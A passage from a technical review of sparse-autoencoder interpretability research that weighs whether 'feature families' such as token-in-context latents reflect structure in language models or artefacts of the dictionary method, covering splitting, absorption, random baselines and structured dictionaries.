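Bricken and colleagues trained several dictionaries on this model, with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Many latents responded to a context, such as DNA sequences, and many others to a token in a context, such as "<" in HTML. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. The researchers had not expected this. They saw the same pattern for other common words, such as "a" and "of", and for punctuation.

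Taking up the suggestion from the SoLU work, they proposed that token-in-context latents might form a two-dimensional family, with the token and the context as its parameters. A hundred latents for one token are much better evidence for a long row of the grid than three neurons for "die". In a one-layer model, researchers can also read a latent's effect on the next token almost directly from the weights. One latent in the smallest dictionary covers "the" in mathematical text and raises the scores of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Narrower latents in a larger dictionary raise more specific words:

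| Field | Words that the latent makes more likely after "the" |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

All three examples fit one template, in which the latent raises the scores of nouns from its field after the word "the". Someone who knew the template could predict what a latent for "the" in organic chemistry would do and check the prediction against word counts from chemistry papers. The examples therefore support a parameterised family, but the researchers chose them as illustrations and did not test the template on latents they had not yet examined.

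The labels are also approximate. The latent for "the" in mathematics fires most strongly on "the", but it also fires on words such as "special" and "this", which can also come before a noun. "A mathematical noun phrase comes next" may describe it better than any single token. If so, the latent belongs in several cells of a grid that has one cell for each pair of token and context.

Testing the second parameter would require comparing rows. Let e(t, c) be the list of changes that the latent for token t in context c makes to the next token's scores. If context has the same effect for every token, then

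e(the, algebra) − e(the, machine learning) ≈ e(a, algebra) − e(a, machine learning).

Larger dictionaries do separate "the" from "a" in technical writing, so the necessary latents may exist. Bricken and colleagues didn't report this comparison.

### Separate latents or a combined one

The sparsity penalty favors latents that combine token and context, even if the model keeps them apart. Suppose the model has one direction for "the" and a perpendicular one for physics, and both are active with strength 1. A dictionary with a separate latent for each incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the combined latent when the dictionary has latents to spare. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)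 describes the same effect for any independent features that occur together.

Bricken and colleagues recognised that the sparsity penalty might be pushing their dictionaries too far towards combined features, but thought the model itself probably uses them to some extent. If "the" and physics were separate features in a one-layer model, their effects on the next token could only add up, whereas a single feature for "the" in physics text allows sharper predictions.

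This argument is weaker for "the" than for "die", because "the" has the same function in every field. An additive code would make nouns more likely after "the" and physics words more likely in physics text, so physics nouns would get both increases. This prediction is reasonable, though perhaps not the best possible, so a combined feature has less to improve. A hundred latents for "the" could therefore reflect a hundred features in the model, or a few dozen that the dictionary has combined.

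### Splitting from 512 to 16,384 latents

Larger dictionaries often have several specific latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent, a pattern called feature splitting. These dictionaries all describe the same model, so the extra detail comes from the dictionary and not from a more capable model. The splitting of neurons in SoLU models, by contrast, involved comparing different models.

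The clearest case is the base64 encoding. A dictionary with 512 latents has one for base64, which seems to fire on all of it. With 4,096 latents, the dictionary has three, including one that tends to fire on letters and another that tends to fire on digits. Unlike the other two, the digit latent makes the model much less likely to predict a digit next. Two digits in a row would usually form a single token, so a token with one digit is rarely followed by another digit.

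The third latent fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. It puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its top examples contained strings that decode to readable characters, while those of the other two latents did not. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has many more for base64.

The three latents form a category, since all concern base64 and predict similar tokens, but they do not form a parameterised family. Letters and digits are two values of one variable, whereas whether the encoded content is text is a different variable, and nobody could have predicted the third latent from the other two. Splitting can produce neat families, as it seems to have done for "the", but it doesn't always do so.

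Bricken and colleagues also traced how three latents for technical text in the smallest dictionary relate to those in larger ones. They linked two latents if their activations were similar enough on the tokens where at least one fired. Latents merged as well as split, so the links did not form a tree in which every narrow latent has one broad parent.

A family with two parameters should produce this pattern. "The" in physics is a special case of both "the" and physics, so it should have two parents. The researchers found that small dictionaries often have latents for a token in any context or for a context with any token, and that larger dictionaries split these into combinations. But a disorderly set of overlapping latents would not form a tree either. Telling the two apart would require checking whether most narrow latents have one token parent and one context parent.

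A larger dictionary contains new latents as well as ones that come from splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) separates the two by comparing each latent's direction with every direction in a smaller dictionary. If the similarity of the closest match exceeds a chosen threshold, the latent counts as a refinement, and otherwise as new. According to a result cited in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, when a dictionary doubles in size, a third of the larger dictionary's latents are new and the rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary.

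The additional latents need not correspond to anything in the model. Shi and colleagues describe a data distribution on which 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieve a lower training loss than the best possible pair of latents. So a larger dictionary can score better, and appear to contain a larger family, just because it has more directions available.

### A model with shuffled weights

Some of these latents might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To check, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model. This kept the distribution of weights but destroyed everything the model had learned. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations.

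Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them. Finding latents for different tokens is therefore not evidence of a learned family, because they also appear in a model that has learned nothing. Latents for a token in a particular context are better evidence, since they were not apparent in the shuffled model. But the researchers judged this by browsing the latents, without counting each kind, and later work with random baselines has been less reassuring.

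The effects of latents on the model's output are stronger evidence, because the dictionary never receives that output during training. Bricken and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude to describe each latent from the text that activates it, and then to judge from the description which next tokens the latent should promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing when a latent activates therefore helps predict which tokens it promotes, but this doesn't show that knowing one latent helps predict another, as a family requires.

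### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model holds limited information about the world, but the one Bricken and colleagues studied had latents for Australia, Canada and Africa that predicted places in those regions, much like CLIP's region neurons. Its latents for people were narrow, and the researchers found nothing clearly comparable to CLIP's emotion neurons.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained much larger dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found many latents for famous people, including Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher and Amelia Earhart, and for countries, including Rwanda, Belgium and Iceland. Many of the country latents also fire on descriptions of a country that don't name it. Olah had imagined that language models might have a family of features for prominent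 people, and these latents show that such features exist, at least as a category.

The researchers then looked at which latents have similar directions. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, are close to the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The researchers also found clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and laboratory techniques around a latent for immunology, with legal immunity some distance away.

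These neighbourhoods support only the weakest sense of "family". The Golden Gate Bridge latent is closest to latents for things that people mention alongside the bridge, rather than to those for other famous bridges, as one might expect if landmark latents were versions of one template. Someone who knows the neighbourhood can guess the subject of a nearby latent but not how the two differ. A constant offset between pairs of related latents, such as a city and its best-known bridge, would be better evidence, but similarity alone can't reveal one.

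Splitting occurs here too. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But the two larger dictionaries also contain a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

One latent in this layer responds to the word "bridge" in several languages, and another to "bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke". Both seem to respond to a concept across languages, unlike the "die" neurons, which each respond to one token in one language.

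### London boroughs and chemical elements

If all the members of a set are known, researchers can measure what fraction of them have a corresponding latent. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase naming each member of a set and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out that member. The standard was fairly lenient, in that a latent for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely have counted as one for Feynman.

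Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many areas of the city, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Chemical elements almost always had a latent if they appear often in the training data, but not if they appear rarely.

The researchers measured this dependence for elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 members of each. In every dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below

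1 / (number of latents that ever fire).

About 12 million latents in the largest dictionary were ever active, so the threshold was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion active latents.

This matters for Olah's comparison with a database, which depends on the table being reasonably full. Combinations are much rarer than their parts. Suppose, as a simplification, that tokens and contexts occur independently and that the same threshold applies to combinations. The following table gives the number of active latents needed for an even chance of finding each combination:

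| | Context covers 1 in 100 tokens | Context covers 1 in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token is 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Token is 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |

A dictionary with 12 million active latents would probably have three of these cells and lack the fourth, whatever the model contains. So any such grid will look full for common tokens in common contexts and empty for rare tokens in rare contexts. "The" may have so many latents because it is among the most common English words.

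An empty cell is weak evidence against a family, because a dictionary can express a concept without giving it a latent of its own. Sonnet clearly has information about the boroughs that lack latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City. With a factored code like this, a dictionary could describe a complete table without having a latent for every cell.

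A filled cell is also weaker evidence than it seems. If frequency alone determines which elements have latents, a nearly complete set of latents for common elements shows only that people often write about those elements, not that the model treats elements as versions of one template. The frequency threshold was roughly the same for all four categories, even though elements form a closed and highly regular system and foods do not. The evidence would be stronger if members of a supposed family had latents more often than unrelated words of equal frequency.

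The researchers could not separate the model's contribution from the dictionary's, because both were trained on similar text. A rare element might lack a latent because Sonnet has no feature for it or because the dictionary was trained on too few examples of it. Training a dictionary on text in which rare elements are common would help distinguish these explanations.

### Parents and children among paper abstracts

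Researchers can't find families by browsing millions of latents, so several groups have tried to automate the search. O'Neill and colleagues looked for latents that fire together. They worked with more than 420,000 abstracts from astronomy and machine learning papers, each represented by an embedding, a list of numbers that an OpenAI model produces to summarise a text.

For each pair of latents, the researchers counted the abstracts on which both fire, C_ij, and divided by the number on which latent i fires, f_i. Suppose a latent for transformers fires on 1,000 abstracts, one for arithmetic in transformers fires on 50, and both fire on 45. Then C_ij/f_i is 0.9 when i is the arithmetic latent and 0.045 when i is the transformer latent. The researchers discarded values of 0.1 or less, kept the strongest links that connect the latents without forming loops, and pointed each link from the more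 frequent latent to the less frequent one. A family is a parent and everything below it. They then removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families.

Typical families had five to seven members. GPT-4o tested them by writing one description for a whole family and using it to predict which new abstracts would activate its members. Depending on the dictionary, between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that passed this test. As dictionaries grew, the share fell for astronomy and rose for machine learning, so it may reflect the method as much as the embeddings. Most families that scored poorly were spurious.

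This is one of the few attempts to measure how common families are, but the families it measures are categories. A description such as "transformer models" can predict when the members fire without specifying how one member differs from another. The method is also badly suited to parameterised families, because it groups latents that fire together, and latents for "die" in German and in Dutch would almost never do so. It could group them only if each fired alongside a broader latent, such as one for "die" in any language.

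O'Neill and colleagues also examined the shape of their families. They reconstructed the embeddings from one family's latents at a time and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. The points lay along straight lines, one for each latent, and the researchers concluded that the families are not curved surfaces. But an abstract that activates only one latent in the family has to lie on that latent's line, whatever the family's true shape, so only abstracts that activate several latents could have shown a curve.

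### Graphs of neighbouring tokens

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, grouped latents by the text around their activations. They drew a graph for each of 2,048 latents from a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. The points in each graph are the 30 tokens that most often appear near strong activations, and a line joins two tokens if they appear together at least three times. They scored how similar the graphs' shapes are without using the identities of the tokens. This makes the method appealing for finding a shared template, because latents for different words could match if their surroundings have a similar structure.

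The researchers sorted the latents into ten clusters and labelled each latent by whether its tokens were mostly symbols, mostly letters, mostly digits or a mixture. They then measured purity, the share of latents whose label matches the majority label in their cluster.

| Basis for clustering | Purity |
|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.760 |
| Similarity of latents' directions | 0.754 |
| Counts of nearby tokens | 0.854 |

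Counting tokens worked better than the graphs. The graphs' score is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the latents were labeled "symbols". Clustering by direction produced no cluster that was mostly letters, and its purity of 0.754 appears to be just the share of symbol latents in the sample. Putting all 2,048 latents into a single cluster would score the same, and the graphs improve on that by about 12 latents.

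Nine of the ten graph clusters consisted mainly of symbol latents. In the tenth, 52% of the latents were labeled "letters". Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token counts and limit their claims to surface patterns. Their text came from templates for 13 kinds of writing, such as Python code and email headers, so some of the patterns may come from the templates. The clusters are at most broad categories, and the study gives no reason to think that their members share a template.

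### Letters, positions and digits

Searching for a specific template has worked better than clustering. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these latents were training errors. In the last layer, they looked for latents that raise or lower the scores of tokens with a particular first letter. A latent qualified if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or of the 100 it suppresses most, started with the same character.

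The researchers found 114 such latents by applying a fixed rule to every latent in the layer, rather than by noticing a few that fit. Of the 114, 21 fired on more than 10% of tokens. Of the 100 tokens that the latent for R affects most, 98 start with R. The counts for M and T are 97 and 99. These latents are one of the best examples of a parameterised family in a language-model dictionary, because the template "change the scores of tokens that start with letter L" describes all of them and anyone can check the parameter L.

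However, the rule selects latents by their effect, so it can't also test whether the template predicts that effect. An independent test would be to predict when each latent fires, for instance that the R latent fires in contexts where a word starting with R is likely. The family also has several latents for some letters, including narrower ones for prefixes such as "br" and "cu", which Sun and colleagues attribute to feature splitting.

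The same study found some latents that track the distance from the start of the sentence, and others that track it from the start of the paragraph or of the whole text. These latents too share a template, whose parameter is the type of boundary and has only three values. Adding extra line breaks did not disturb the paragraph latents, so they seem to follow real paragraphs. Distance is not a family parameter here, because it corresponds to how strongly the activations point along one latent's direction.

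Other dictionaries have a separate latent for each position. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Sonnet that fire at particular places in a list, whatever the items are. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) found a similar group in Gemma 2 2B while studying a latent that fires on months in dates such as "1st of January". When they added its direction to the model's activations, the model wrote years, which activated separate latents for the second, third and last digits. These latents don't fit the pattern exactly, since the second-digit latent responds mostly to 9 and the third-digit latent responds to years in the 2000s.

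A variable such as position can therefore appear as the strength of one latent or as a row of separate latents. Counting latents can also overstate the number of members in a family. Sun and colleagues found that most latents with very high firing rates come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the dictionary needs two latents to cover both directions along a single line. Such a pair looks like a family with two members, but the model may have only one variable.

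## Whether the families belong to the model or to the dictionary method

As the example of "the" in physics text showed, the sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to combine a token and a context into one feature when the model represents them separately. This is a serious objection to the families in language models, because the largest families come from SAEs.

### Nine latents from six features

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* illustrates the problem using a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose the six features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input has one colour and one shape, each with strength 1. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct every input perfectly, and their penalties match those in the example of "the" and physics.

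| Dictionary | Latents | Active on each input | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each colour and each shape | 6 | 2 | 2λ |
| One latent for each coloured shape | 9 | 1 | √2 λ, or about 1.41λ |

Researchers fix the length of each latent's direction at 1 because an SAE could otherwise keep lowering the penalty by lengthening its directions and shrinking its activations. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. This limit also favours the nine combined latents, because using one latent instead of two lets another latent represent something else in the input.

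A dictionary with enough latents will therefore tend to learn all nine combinations. It would also learn nine latents if the model had nine separate features, so finding all nine does not show whether the model combines features or has a separate one for each combination.

The effect is limited because combined latents take up many more places in a dictionary, which therefore has room only for those that represent common pairs. A combined latent also works well only if its two parts keep the same relative strength. If the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, the latent for an equal mixture leaves a squared error of at least (a − b)²/2. With strengths of 1 and 0.5, the error is at least 0.125, and two separate latents do better if λ is small. Contexts may be harder to combine with tokens than the example suggests, because a text can be more or less about physics, while a token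 is either present or absent.

### Words missing from "starts with S"

The sparsity penalty also distorts latents when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a token in Gemma 2 2B. Letters make a good test case because all 26 members of the family are known. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for SAE latents with a direction similar to the probe's. For each letter, one or two latents stood out.

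By that count the family is complete, but its template is unreliable. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

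Switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers left its "starts with S" component in place and switched off only the rest, the effect disappeared. They call this absorption because the narrow latent has absorbed part of the broad feature.

They also proved that absorption lowers the penalty. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S", f₂ the direction for "short", and δ the share of f₁ that the "short" latent has absorbed. On the word "short", the main latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the "short" latent with strength 1, so the reconstruction is

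(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1, but the activations add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest when absorption is complete. The proof lets the lengths of the directions vary. With lengths fixed at 1, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to √2 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

Experiments with artificial data support this. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on data made from four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, which suggests that a dictionary with only as many latents as features can keep independent features apart. When a narrow feature occurred only alongside a broad one, the SAE showed absorption. The absorption was weaker but still present when the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5% of the time.

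The same thing could happen to language features. Every "die" in German text is also German text, so if a model has features for both, an SAE may learn a German latent that skips "die" and other common words. The dictionary would then look more conjunctive than the model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a dictionary has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even though the general category may be the one the model uses.

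Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and they think their measure underestimates it. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Researchers have also found the most token-in-context latents in larger dictionaries.

### Breaking "Einstein" into parts

If large dictionaries combine features, a second dictionary might separate them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests this with a meta-SAE, an SAE that learns to reconstruct another SAE's directions instead of a model's activations. The researchers trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 parts on the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. About four parts were active for each direction.

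A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. A latent for rugby broke down into parts for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. To check the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on the model's activations.

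Together, the parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% might include something specific to Einstein that no sum of general parts can capture, or it might just be error. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary, so its parts could themselves be combinations.

This is evidence against treating every latent as a separate feature of the model, but it may still help researchers organise features. Someone who knows the parts can predict much of a latent's direction without studying that latent. That is close to what Olah hoped to gain from feature families, even if the model uses a factored code.

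How much a dictionary combines features also depends on how researchers train it. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a training penalty for latents that decompose into others. With the same average number of active latents, those trained with the penalty fired together less often and scored higher on automated tests of interpretability than those trained without it. A stronger penalty had a larger effect.

### Dictionaries for random networks

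Some families could come from the text itself, without any learning by the model. In the one-layer model with shuffled weights, Bricken and colleagues had found many latents for single tokens. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, carried out a similar check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

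- one with every weight replaced by random noise of matching mean and variance;
- one with the same replacement except in the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back;
- the model as it was before training.

In one control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

The researchers trained an SAE on each layer they studied and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

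The random models' latents were simpler, however, and most responded to only one or a few tokens, such as "papers", "tasks" or "small". In the trained models, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, such as different words about economic development. The random models can still produce readable latents because each token enters the network as the same vector every time, and random weights seem to preserve much of the structure in those vectors.

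A high interpretability score is therefore no evidence that a model has learned a family. But the result does not show that every latent in a trained model is an artefact, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. The result also has little bearing on evidence from how a latent affects predictions, because a random model makes no sensible predictions.

Token-in-context latents are harder to attribute to either the model or the dictionary method. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate a latent, and by that measure a latent for "the" in physics text looks as simple as one for "the" anywhere. A random transformer also mixes earlier words into each token's activations, so a large dictionary trained on one might separate "the" by topic too. Bricken and colleagues noticed no such latents in their shuffled model, but it had only one layer. Counting token-in-context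 latents in a large random model would show how many of the hundred or more latents for "the" depend on training.

### Evidence from effects and interventions

One argument that SAE families belong to the model is that their latents affect its output, which isn't used to train the dictionary. But interventions can be misleading. Switching off the "short" latent, for example, had a large effect on spelling, but that effect came entirely from the broader feature the latent had absorbed.

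A better test is to check whether the parts of a combination have more effect together than separately. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) keeps or removes different subsets of latents, leaves everything else in the activations unchanged and measures the model's response. Suppose that a dictionary has one latent for "die" and another for German. Let s(1, 1) be the score of a possible next token when both are present, s(1, 0) the score with only "die", s(0, 1) the score with only German and s(0, 0) the score with neither. Their interaction is

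s(1, 1) − s(1, 0) − s(0, 1) + s(0, 0).

If the four scores are 5, 1, 2 and 1, the interaction is 3. An interaction of zero would mean that the two effects add up, leaving nothing for a separate combination feature to explain. A large interaction shows that "die" in German has a larger effect than the word's and the language's separate effects added together. The model may still not have combined the two at the layer under study, because later layers could compute the combination from a factored code.

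Chanin and colleagues' method for the "short" latent suggests a way to test this. Researchers could take the latent for "die" in German, keep the components that point towards "die" in general and German in general, and switch off the rest. If this harmed the model's predictions after "die" in German, the layer would contain something specific to that combination.

Interventions also need random baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test that edits facts about a city. The researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there. On this kind of test, an SAE with restricted directions scored 0.73 and a fully trained one scored 0.72.

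Training could still adjust the directions in that baseline, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A vector of length 1 can meet this limit and still have a component of length 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to its starting point. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, while fully trained SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74. Learned directions therefore help, though by less than one might expect. The test also involves learning which latents to replace, so it measures what groups of latents can do and provides little evidence about any one of them.

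Steering, which means strengthening a latent to change what the model writes, also has problems. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's steering experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic effect, but it depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing latents with similar themes. This is a particular problem for families, because a researcher has to show that the latents for "die" in German and Dutch have different effects.

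### Dictionaries with the structure built in

If tokens and contexts form a regular grid, a dictionary designed around that grid should reconstruct activations as well as an ordinary one while using fewer learned parameters. Several groups have built structured dictionaries, most of them to improve SAEs rather than to test for feature families, but their results are still relevant.

Matryoshka SAEs, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, contain smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first m₁ latents have to reconstruct the input by themselves, as do the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. A latent for "starts with S" in the smallest dictionary therefore has to fire on "short" too, because the narrower latent that would otherwise cover that word may not be available. This discourages absorption but does not reduce the number of parameters.

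*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns latents to parents and allows a latent to fire only if its parent does. On GPT-2 Small, this SAE reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE or a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents. It was about as good as the Matryoshka SAE at avoiding absorption and combined features. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, as one would expect if they represent different values of one variable.

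These trees are hierarchies and not necessarily parameterised families. Each latent has only one parent at the level above, so a latent for "the" in physics text cannot descend from both a latent for "the" and a latent for physics. Cao and colleagues also found that two latents firing together is weak evidence that their meanings are related. In one of their SAEs, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" fired weakly, for no apparent reason, whenever a latent for political words such as "Republican" fired. Their training method discourages such pairs but does not eliminate them, and it leaves many latents that never fire.

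A grid needs separate latents for its two variables. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) come closer to providing them in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They argue that ordinary SAEs find so many token-specific latents because training treats each token as unrelated to its neighbours. In their SAE, 20% of the latents have to keep similar activations from one token to the next, which pushes them to represent context. The other 80% can represent whatever is left.

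In Gemma 2 2B, probes on these SAEs were much better than probes on ordinary SAEs at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. They were about as good at identifying parts of speech, and the SAEs' reconstructions remained competitive. Much of the information about context can evidently be separated from the tokens, which supports the objection that ordinary dictionaries combine the two more than they have to. But the result does not rule out conjunctive features, because the free latents could still include combinations such as "the" in physics text.

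### Latents as products

The design closest to a grid is KronSAE, from Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*. It divides the dictionary into small groups, each with two sets of detectors. If u₁, u₂, … are the activations of the first set and v₁, v₂, … those of the second, each pair produces a latent with activation

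zᵢⱼ = √(uᵢvⱼ) if both are positive, and 0 otherwise.

If the first set contained detectors for "die" and "was" and the second contained detectors for German and Dutch, the four products would be exactly the latents of a token-in-language family. Eight detectors, four in each set, produce 16 latents, so a dictionary with 16,384 latents needs only 8,192 detectors.

KronSAE passes a version of the test. On Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, it explained about as much variance as ordinary SAEs. Cutting the computation needed to calculate the activations by more than 40% reduced the variance explained by less than 1%. The latents were also easier to interpret than those of ordinary SAEs and tended to show less absorption.

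However, only half of the dictionary has this structure, because every latent keeps its own direction for reconstructing the input. Halving the number of detectors therefore removes only about a quarter of the parameters. The reconstruction directions start as sums of the two detectors' directions, but training can change each one independently, so a latent for "die" in German and one for "die" in Dutch may be related only in when they fire.

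The detectors that KronSAE learns don't each represent a single concept either. One responds to the suffix "-like", geographical directions and spiritual matters. The table shows the results of combining it with the four detectors in the other set.

| Second detector | Combined latent |
|---|---|
| Comparisons using "than" and "as" | The suffix "-like" |
| Particular names, terms and abbreviations | Medical terms for steroids and hormones |
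| Spiritual concepts and the word "as" | Spirituality and consciousness |
| Directions and regions | Directions that divide up regions |

The latents in this table share only a polysemantic detector, whereas those in a real family would share a token or a context. The second detector mostly selects one of the first detector's meanings. The latent for steroids doesn't obviously follow from either of its parts. Kurochkin and colleagues found other groups with related subjects, such as numbers, but this example shows that a dictionary can save parameters by reusing detectors for unrelated things. Efficient reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that features share a template.

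The detectors may also matter less to reconstruction than the test assumes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE whose detectors had fixed random directions still explained about 60% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 85% for a fully trained one.

More generally, a dictionary can fit well without finding the right features. The same study created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the SAE with the best reconstruction had more absorption and feature splitting than an ordinary SAE.

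A stricter version of KronSAE would also build each latent's direction from shared parts, so that

dᵢⱼ = pᵢ + qⱼ,

where pᵢ belongs to the token and qⱼ to the context. A grid of 100 tokens and 100 contexts would then need 200 directions instead of 10,000. As with the grid of tokens and languages, a perfect fit would give no reason to assume separate features for the combinations. If separate features form a regular family, the shared parts should predict most of each direction, and a small correction for each combination should improve both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Repeating the test on a random network would show how much of that regularity the model had learned.

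## The geometry of families: parallel offsets and curves

If the features for tokens in languages form a regular grid, researchers can look for it in the features' directions without training a new kind of dictionary. Suppose the direction for token X in language Y is a sum, v(X, Y) = a(X) + b(Y). The step between two languages is then the same for every token:

v(die, German) − v(die, Dutch) = b(German) − b(Dutch) = v(in, German) − v(in, Dutch).

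The four directions are the corners of a parallelogram. Real directions won't fit exactly, so a fuller description adds an interaction term c(X, Y):

v(X, Y) = m + a(X) + b(Y) + c(X, Y).

Here m is the average of all the directions in the grid, m + a(X) is the average for token X, m + b(Y) is the average for language Y, and c(X, Y) is whatever remains. In a complete grid of T tokens and L languages, the squared lengths add up:

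Σ‖v − m‖² = L Σ‖a(X)‖² + T Σ‖b(Y)‖² + Σ‖c(X, Y)‖².

Dividing the last term by the left-hand side gives the interaction's share of the variance. A small share can be misleading, as this made-up grid shows:

| | German | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| "die" | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, −1) |
| "in" | (−2, 1, −1) | (−2, −1, 1) |

The first number depends only on the token, the second only on the language, and the third is the interaction. The step from Dutch to German is (0, 2, 2) for "die" and (0, 2, −2) for "in", so the two steps are perpendicular. The interaction's share is still just 4/24, or a sixth, but only because the tokens differ so much from each other.

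Dividing the interaction by the sum of the interaction and language terms is more informative, and gives 4/8, or a half. For random directions this ratio is typically about (T − 1)/T, which is also a half when there are two tokens. So in this example, the shared effect of language is no larger than it would be by chance.

Nobody appears to have published either figure for token-in-language features. A related study, *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020), tried to split word vectors in multilingual BERT into a part for the language and a perpendicular part for the word's meaning. That split has no interaction term and applies to a word's whole vector, so it can't show whether the model has a separate feature for each combination of token and language.

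### Countries and capitals in Gemma 2

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for parallelograms in Gemma 2 2B without choosing the latents in advance. They took the difference between the directions of every pair of latents and grouped similar differences with a standard clustering algorithm. Two pairs with the same difference form a parallelogram. If the differences point the same way but have different lengths, the pairs form a trapezoid, which Li and colleagues also counted.

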